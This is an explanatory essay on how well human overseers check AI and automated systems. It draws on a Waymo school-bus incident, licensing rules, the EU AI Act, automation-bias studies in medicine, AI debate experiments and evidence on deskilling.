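At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for a bus like this. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These preliminary findings come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

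In the report, the senator used the incident to ask whether the assistant had an American licence. However, the investigators found that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the incident is poor evidence against overseas staff. The question put to the assistant also required no knowledge of Texas law. The assistant only had to recognise a school bus with its lights on, and failed to.

Five other vehicles passed the bus, and their drivers presumably had licences and a clear view. A driving licence seems to do little to prevent this kind of mistake.

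Companies had assured the senator that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but this car accepted it. The car had made the right decision at first, and human help made the outcome worse. The investigators have not yet explained the assistant's answer, but haste is one possibility. Waymo measures its assistants on both speed and accuracy, and a company that does this must ensure that staff don't rush questions where a mistake could kill a child.

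A design change might help more than a stricter credential. A car that has stopped for a possible school bus loses very little by waiting, so it could be designed to move only after two assistants independently agree. If each wrongly answers "No" once in 100 cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will do so in the same case only once in 10,000. In practice their mistakes would be somewhat related because both would see the same video, but the second opinion would still take little extra time and labour.

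Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, after the federal road safety regulator began looking into similar incidents. The problem seems to have persisted, and in November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### Trading algorithms, drones and reactors

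Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has required some people who work on trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass the traders' exam, even though the machine does the trading. The rule covers whoever is mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, and whoever supervises that work day to day. A junior programmer who writes code to a lead developer's design generally doesn't have to register.

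The exam covers trading rules but not programming. A physicist might build an algorithm that places and cancels orders to mislead other traders, without knowing that this is illegal. Passing the exam makes a later claim of ignorance much less believable, and registration gives FINRA a named person whom it can fine or bar from the industry. For this purpose, the person doesn't need to be able to trade well by hand. The requirement exists mainly to make people answerable for the algorithm, which is also why it covers the designer, who may be absent when something goes wrong.

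American drone regulation has been moving towards approving organisations rather than individual pilots. Under the rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, each pilot needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Applicants must be at least 16 and pass a knowledge test, but they don't have to show that they can fly. A pilot needs special permission to fly more than one drone at a time.

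In August 2025 the FAA proposed a different system for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, for example to deliver parcels. The company operating the drones would need a permit or a certificate, depending on the risk. It would appoint an operations supervisor to take overall responsibility and flight coordinators to watch the flights. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA reasons that these drones fly themselves, so piloting skill is of little use, and that the company makes the important decisions about maintenance, routes and training. British law takes a similar approach to driverless journeys.

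Under this approach, a company can save money by training its staff badly, and the regulator may not notice until something crashes. The approach works only if the regulator inspects the training and can ground the fleet.

Nuclear regulation offers the clearest principle for choosing between the approaches. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each operator of an existing power reactor individually, after a written exam and an operating test, because a wrong or late action could make an accident worse. In October 2024 it published a draft of Part 53, a set of rules for new reactor designs, which would still require individual licences at plants where someone has to act to keep an accident under control. A plant that can control accidents through its physical properties and automatic systems could instead train and examine its own operators under a programme that the Commission has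 approved. Those operators would still have to monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down.

The principle would justify California's decision to require permits for remote drivers of driverless cars but not for assistants, provided that a car is safe when an assistant doesn't answer. The justification is weaker when an assistant gives a wrong answer and the car acts on it.

### How many machines one person can cover

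A well-qualified overseer with too much to watch may do worse than a less qualified one with time to think. Medicine has some evidence on this. An American anaesthetist often covers several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee stays with each patient. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, studied more than half a million operations at 23 American hospitals, matching similar patients whose anaesthetists had covered different numbers of operations at once.

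When anaesthetists covered an average of one to two operations at once, 5.06% of patients died or had a major complication within 30 days. With three to four operations, the figure was 5.75%, or about one extra patient in 145. Anaesthetists in both groups had the same kind of credential. Hospitals may assign each anaesthetist more operations on days when other things are also going wrong, so the extra operations may not explain the whole difference. But the risk rose gradually with the number of operations, as one would expect if divided attention was causing harm. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays for an anaesthetist to direct up to four operations at once, so even the group with the worst results was within Medicare's limit.

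These anaesthetists were supervising people, who can call for help in ways a machine might not. Remote assistants also have a different job, since they answer questions and don't watch continuously. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and about 3,000 cars, or one assistant for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on the workload

$$\rho=\frac{N\lambda s}{c}$$

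where $N$ is the number of cars, $\lambda$ is how often each car asks for help per hour, $s$ is the time an assistant spends on each request, in hours, and $c$ is the number of assistants. If $\rho$ is above one, requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them and the queue keeps growing. Suppose a request takes 30 seconds. With all 3,000 cars on the road, 70 assistants could keep up only if each car asked fewer than 2.8 times an hour. Waymo doesn't publish $\lambda$, so outsiders can't tell how close it comes to that limit.

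Averages also hide the worst case, when many cars need help at once. If 500 cars each needed two minutes of help at the same moment, 70 assistants would take about 15 minutes to help them all. Something like this happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when too few assistants were available, however well qualified they were. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

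California has since required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. This is a good kind of rule because it limits how many cars each person can supervise without fixing a ratio that better software would soon make obsolete. But it covers only calls from officials, not requests from the cars. California only asks companies to explain how they decide on staff numbers for those requests, and section 14 of the German ordinance sets no limit on how many cars a supervisor may cover.

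Zoox said in its letter to the senator that it monitors how busy its assistants are and takes robotaxis out of service when the assistants have too much to do. This is a sensible safeguard, and regulators could require it of every company. They should also require tests for events that affect a whole fleet at once, such as a power cut.

Tiredness also reduces how much one person can cover. California limits working hours for people who remotely drive heavy trucks, but not for those who remotely drive cars. Companies set their own rules for assistants. These vary a lot, and passengers have no way of knowing what kind of shift their assistant is on. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks.

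### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has much broader oversight rules, which cover uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The rules wouldn't apply directly to a German driverless car, because the Act mostly leaves road vehicles to separate legislation.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions and to stop it. The design should help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

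Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a bank. The organisation must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

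The Act doesn't define necessary competence. It requires no exam, degree or minimum hours of training, and doesn't state whether the overseer must be able to do the task unaided. It also sets no general limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Suppose a company uses AI to rank 10,000 job applications, and the only overseer is an assistant from the personnel department who has spent a morning reading the manual. It is unclear whether that would be legal. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, which may fill part of the gap, but a provider has little reason to demand expensive overseers when that could make its product harder to sell.

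The Act sets a specific rule for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators can waive this rule for police, border and migration work if they consider it disproportionate, even though that work includes some of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

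Some vagueness is reasonable in a law that covers recruitment, credit and exam marking together. A hospital can assign oversight to a doctor who is already licensed, but there is no licensed profession for checking credit scores. Still, "necessary" has to mean something an employer can check beforehand and an inspector can check later. The German test for helpers would be a good model, because people taking it have to deal with simulated failures of the system they will oversee. A bank could similarly test its overseers by giving them past loan decisions that include known mistakes and recording how many of the mistakes they find in the time they would normally have.

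The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Until December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 don't bind the companies that already use AI to rank applicants.

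## Whether task experts make better overseers

German law requires an engineer to supervise a driverless car, while the EU AI Act leaves open whether an overseer must be able to do the task unaided. People who are expert at a task usually catch more of an AI's mistakes than non-experts do, but they also replace some of its right answers with wrong ones. If the AI makes few mistakes, the answers they spoil can outnumber the ones they fix.

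### When an overseer helps

Let $e$ be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, $d$ the share of those that the overseer corrects, and $f$ the share of right outputs that the overseer spoils. Without an overseer the error rate is $e$. With one it is

$$e(1-d)+(1-e)f$$

because some of the AI's mistakes get through and the overseer adds some new ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the overseer helps only when

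$$ed>(1-e)f$$

An overseer who corrects half of the wrong outputs (d = 0.5) and spoils 2% of the right ones (f = 0.02) reduces errors only if the AI is wrong often enough. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the overseer fixes 5% of all outputs and spoils 1.8%, so the error rate falls to 6.8%. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same overseer fixes 0.5% and spoils almost 2%, so the error rate rises to about 2.5%. The break-even point is an AI error rate of $f/(d+f)$, or 3.8% for this overseer. If a software update takes the AI below that rate, the overseer will start adding more errors than they remove, and probably nobody will notice.

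Mistakes are seldom equally harmful, and reviews cost money. If an uncorrected AI mistake does harm $H$, a spoiled output does harm $S$ and each review costs $c$, oversight is worthwhile when

$$edH>(1-e)fS+c$$

Suppose that in cancer screening every AI mistake is a missed tumour and every output the overseer spoils is a needless recall of a healthy patient. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the same overseer does more good than harm when a missed tumour is at least four times as bad as a needless recall, leaving aside the cost of the review. If a missed tumour costs 100 units and a needless recall costs 5, reviewing each scan is worth up to 0.4 units.

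Some overseers can only stop the AI and can't supply a better answer. Stopping it has its own cost $W$, usually a delay, even when the AI was about to make a mistake. The condition becomes

$$ed(H-W)>(1-e)fW+c$$

Even a nervous overseer who often stops the AI for no reason is useful when waiting does little harm, as with a car that has stopped near a school bus. But a stop button achieves very little if stopping is almost as harmful as the mistake, which could be true of a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

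### Radiologists and false suggestions

Expertise should raise $d$, and the clearest evidence that it does comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. They graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

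Radiologists at all three levels of experience graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The table applies these rates to the 40 later mammograms and adds a study of knee scans for comparison.

| Overseers | AI wrong ($e$) | Wrong outputs corrected ($d$) | Right outputs spoiled ($f$) | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy with overseer |
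|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 20% | 20% | 70% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 30% | 25% | 19% | 70% | 64% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% | 18% | 70% | 71% |
| Clinicians reading knee scans | 9% | 67% | 0.7% | 91% | 96% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the simulated AI would have done alone, by about one percentage point. With their $d$ and $f$, the break-even error rate is 28%, so they would have worsened the results of an AI with a lower error rate than that.

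The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists. They often disagree about a grade, but here changing the correct grade to a neighbouring one counts as turning a right answer into a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. It was wrong 30% of the time, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a system with that error rate.

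Experience also protected readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where the AI wrongly marked bulging arteries on some brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The study had only nine readers, so it can't show that experts are immune, and the mammogram results suggest that they aren't.

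### Knee scans

The knee-scan study gives a much better picture of oversight. Forty clinicians each examined 200 scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. The clinicians alone were right 87.2% of the time, and the AI alone about 91%. Together they reached 96.4%, because the clinicians corrected two-thirds of the AI's mistakes and hardly ever rejected its correct answers.

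*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites this study as an example of the oversight failure the EU AI Act warns about, because automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with the AI. The figure is correct but misleading, because it represents 132 diagnoses out of 8,000, while the AI corrected 833 that the same clinicians had got wrong without it.

Fifteen of the clinicians were orthopaedic doctors with no training in sports medicine. On their own they were right 79% of the time, far less often than the AI, but with its help they reached 95.5%. An overseer therefore doesn't have to be better than the AI at the task, as long as the two tend to make mistakes on different cases. The sports medicine specialists reached 98.2% with the AI's help, but their lead over the non-specialists shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 2.7.

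The display probably helped, because it showed how reliable the AI had been at each level of confidence, so the clinicians knew which diagnoses to check again. Even so, the AI misled them most often when its confidence was low. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them, so an overseer's own account is poor evidence of how well they resist automation bias.

The researchers also estimated that if the software hid its diagnosis for the 16 riskiest scans, clinicians would be misled 42% less often and would lose only 3% of the helpful corrections. The researchers chose those scans using the same data, so the benefit might be smaller with new patients. Still, a hospital could make this change much faster than it could train more specialists.

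### Doctors with AI against AI alone

Most research on AI assistance tests whether doctors do better with AI than without it. Deciding whether an overseer is needed requires comparing doctors who use AI with the AI alone.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. But on average the combination did slightly worse (0.23 standard deviations) than the better of the two alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) notes that the combination outperformed both when the AI was no better than the people. The experiments tested older systems, and it has since become rarer for AI to be no better than the people it works with.

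Trials with language models have given similar results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 American doctors on written cases. Those using ordinary resources such as search engines scored 75%. Doctors who consulted a customised version of GPT-4 scored 85% if they saw its opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first. The paper reports GPT-4's score alone as 87% in the results section and 90% in the abstract, and neither group of doctors who used it differed significantly from it. Consulting the AI raised the doctors' scores considerably, but there was no sign that adding a doctor improved on the AI alone.

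Everett and colleagues also suspected that when doctors gave their opinion first, the AI's supposedly independent assessment was biased towards that opinion, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

The gap was much wider in a trial of difficult kidney cases, where three-quarters of the 97 participants were kidney specialists. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among a doctor's top three. Doctors were right 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with suggestions from GPT-5, while GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

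Using these doctors as a check on GPT-5 would therefore have lowered accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. They must have discarded at least a quarter of its right answers to end up so far below it, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

In 178 cases in the trial, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor ended up with the right diagnosis in only 85 of them. Automation bias was not the problem, since only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion. Kidney specialists didn't gain detectably more or less from the AI than other doctors, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

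These were tidy written cases, each built around one diagnosis, whereas real patients' records are full of gaps and irrelevant details. Doctors might add more in a clinic, where somebody has to notice what the file leaves out. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and found that doctors with AI didn't consistently beat AI alone. The evidence is still thin. The review's combined estimate of how much AI improves doctors' accuracy rests on two studies, and its confidence interval runs from a 92% reduction to a 33-fold increase.

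### Why people reject good advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with someone, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

Task skill did help: in the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, those who did better unaided also did better with advice. Explanations from the AI help less reliably. They gave expert dermatologists no further improvement. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI cut accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

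Berger and colleagues tested a different arrangement, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which is expensive, but a hospital could save its best diagnosticians for those cases.

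Whether it beats the AI alone depends on how good the people are. Let $p$ be the chance that a person is right and $a$ the chance that the AI is. If there are two possible answers and everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the final decision is right with probability

$$pa+p^2(1-a)+(1-p)ap$$

The three terms cover the case where the first person and the AI are both right, and the two cases where only one of them is and the second person sides with that one. Setting this above $a$ and rearranging gives

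$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If an AI is right 90% of the time, people need to be right more than 75% of the time to improve on it. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they need to be right more than about 91% of the time, and at 99.9% the threshold is about 97%. Overseers therefore need to be more skilful as AI gets better, and for some tasks nobody will be good enough.

Mistakes are usually related, however, because hard cases are hard for everyone. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes care safer only if the clinician and the model don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons, and proposes that hospitals audit for these shared failures.

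That is a reason not to choose overseers by task skill alone. A nurse who has met the patient may notice that the file describes somebody else, while a specialist reading the same file as the AI may repeat its mistake. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists performed better on average when given more information about the patient's context, but not when given AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these errors, a hospital should usually assign each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

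### Judging answers one could not have found

AI safety researchers face an extreme version of this problem, because they want humans to be able to supervise systems with more knowledge than any human expert. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who couldn't have found the answer alone decides between them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested oversight by non-experts, using questions about stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The AI debaters had the text and could quote from it, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. They lacked the knowledge that the task required and relied on their ability to follow an argument and compare evidence.

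Other experiments have had weaker results. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that judges did about as well without human-written arguments as with them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the judge had all the information and was worse at reasoning, as real overseers often are.

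Debate can also help people with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI systems had argued opposite sides than after consulting a single AI adviser.

Debate suits tasks where a non-expert can check the evidence, as when a tenant confirms that a clause is in the lease or that a court case exists. Debate is less promising when the evidence takes training to see, such as a faint shadow on a scan. The experiments usually guaranteed that one of the two answers was right. In real use, both debaters may be wrong, perhaps because they share faulty training, and then neither has a reason to point it out.

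Some basic ability is still necessary. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. On that task, the arrangement with two independent people did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations.

### The four conditions

Accuracy at the task is only part of what makes an overseer effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an account by Sterz and colleagues (2024) in which oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions. The overseer needs the power to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise and reduce the risk (epistemic access), control over their own actions, which they might lack if drunk or exhausted (self-control), and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

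A professional licence doesn't show whether its holder has the power to intervene. A radiologist with 20 years' experience can't correct a report that the software sends before anyone opens it. The employer and the software's designer decide whether the radiologist can intervene, so inspectors should check the workplace rather than the radiologist's certificates.

Licences do much more to test knowledge, but mainly knowledge of the task. They don't test whether the overseer knows where this particular AI tends to fail, has access to the original evidence or has time to look at it. Faas and colleagues asked people with a background in psychology or computer science to check an AI's marking of student tests in their subject. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, and a harder qualifying exam wouldn't have changed that. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating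 and ineffective.

A licence is a weak test of self-control. Holders may have to pass a medical examination and can lose the licence for drinking, but neither rule shows whether someone is alert at four in the morning. Licensing authorities also check intentions to some extent, by setting character requirements and threatening to revoke licences. That threat is a good reason to prefer licensed overseers when a dishonest one could do serious harm. But someone who is bored, or whose manager rewards speed, may approve outputs without reading them and still keep a clean record.

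Most of what an overseer needs therefore depends on the job, not the person's credentials. Even task knowledge may fade if the overseer stops doing the task.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can make matters worse. He argues that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect, but that the policies still make officials and the public more comfortable with flawed algorithms because a human seems to be in charge. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the overseer instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

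Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) share part of this worry in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warning that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A hospital manager might accept an AI that is wrong 30% of the time because a radiologist reviews every image, but going by the mammogram experiment, the final error rate would be 38% if the radiologist were inexperienced.

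Green's first premise is too broad. The clinicians reading knee scans caught most of the AI's mistakes, so some people can do such checking well. Overseers can also be useful without catching many individual errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from monitoring a system's overall results over days or weeks. Someone monitoring overall results might notice that an algorithm treats one group unfairly, and have it retrained or withdrawn. A named overseer also gives people someone to complain to, although this helps only if the overseer has the power to change the decision.

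Legislators can also write rules that don't reward companies just for having an overseer. Bauer reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category if the reviewer can't actually overturn its output. But he also points out that a regulator can easily see whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, and less easily whether that overseer would catch a mistake.

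Green's remedy deals with this better than his critics do. He would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start. The break-even calculation implies that agencies should measure both how many known mistakes their overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly overrule at normal working speed. If only the first were counted, someone who rejected every output would get a perfect score. An agency should repeat the test whenever the AI changes substantially. If its overseers fall short of break-even, it should approve the system only if the AI is good enough without them.

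## How overseers acquire and keep their skill

People mostly learn to spot mistakes in a task by doing it themselves, so when an AI does the task, they lose that practice. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then watches a machine that rarely fails, and has to take over when it does. This takes more skill than normal operation, because a plant that has just failed is harder to run, but even someone who once ran the plant well by hand may be out of practice by then.

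Watching the machine isn't enough to build or keep an overseer's skill. Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some plants make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Classroom lessons don't help much either, because operators learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing the result.

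Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of automated plants, unlike the first, would never have run them by hand. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, might therefore need the most spending on training.

An overseer can lack a skill because it has faded, because they never acquired it or because they learned it wrongly. *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (Belshaw, 2026) discusses all three. A faded skill may return with some practice, while someone who never had it needs the full training. A wrongly learned skill is harder to notice because the person feels competent. A trainee radiologist who learned from an AI that overlooks small wrist fractures might confidently call a broken wrist normal. This problem is also the hardest of the three to study, because most experiments only measure how well people do without AI, and a low score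 could reflect either ignorance or a mistaken belief.

### Pilots without their computers

Casner and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots flew well by hand. Only two said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make. Yet when all 16 flew an approach this way, only one strayed from the path to the runway and only two from the correct angle of descent.

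The pilots did much worse when they had to work out their position without the navigation computer. Only one completed an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the published minimum height.

The researchers also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with an altimeter, but 12 still followed it until they had left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 let the aircraft get close to a stall.

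The more often pilots' minds wandered, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56). Following the computer's work closely may preserve some skill, though less able pilots may also daydream more. The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much of the pilots' weakness was due to automation.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

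Endoscopists pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The centres used it on some days but not others, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided.

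In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had about 28 years' experience on average.

There are several reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier doctors may have been tired or short of time. Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, rather than just change their habits. The two centres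 with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

Another reason for doubt is that on days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had it. Something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

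Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm rather than patients with an adenoma, so the detection rates in the two countries aren't directly comparable.

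| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by then, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between working with it and without it. The fall in the Polish doctors' performance could therefore come from a habit of relying on AI that disappears once doctors stop using it.

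However, the Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss. Among experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland.

In a survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Their fear may prove justified, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reported in October 2026 that only the Polish study had found direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

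### Learning with AI from the start

The evidence on people who are still learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign them to use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that used an unfamiliar software library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Programmers who used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and those whoworked without it averaged about 65%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill an overseer needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to find errors.

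How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and chose their own methods, so the two who asked questions may just have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later.

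*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%, according to Tsipursky's *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026). In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised alone. The hints prevented this harm, but students who had used the tutor did only about as well as those who had practised alone.

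Newer studies conflict. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. But Tsipursky also describes a field study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, though the study covered only six people.

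Part of the explanation may be how much the AI leaves for the learner to do. A system that marks a polyp shows a trainee what to look for but still leaves them to steer the camera and examine the spot, while a chatbot that solves an equation leaves a student only the copying. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also concludes that the results depend heavily on how people interact with the AI. It cautions that these results don't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale, because nobody yet measures unaided skill across whole workforces.

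### Licences that outlast the skill

A licence shows that its holder could do the task on the day of the exam. Aviation regulators recognise that skills fade, so they limit how long pilots can go without flying, with different limits for different kinds of flying. According to Casner, American pilots may still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but they may not fly by instruments, which takes more reasoning, after six months.

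Rules based on recent activity made sense when pilots practised their skills by flying. The pilots in Casner's study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, yet nearly all made significant errors without the navigation computer. Hours on duty are therefore poor evidence that an overseer could manage without the AI.

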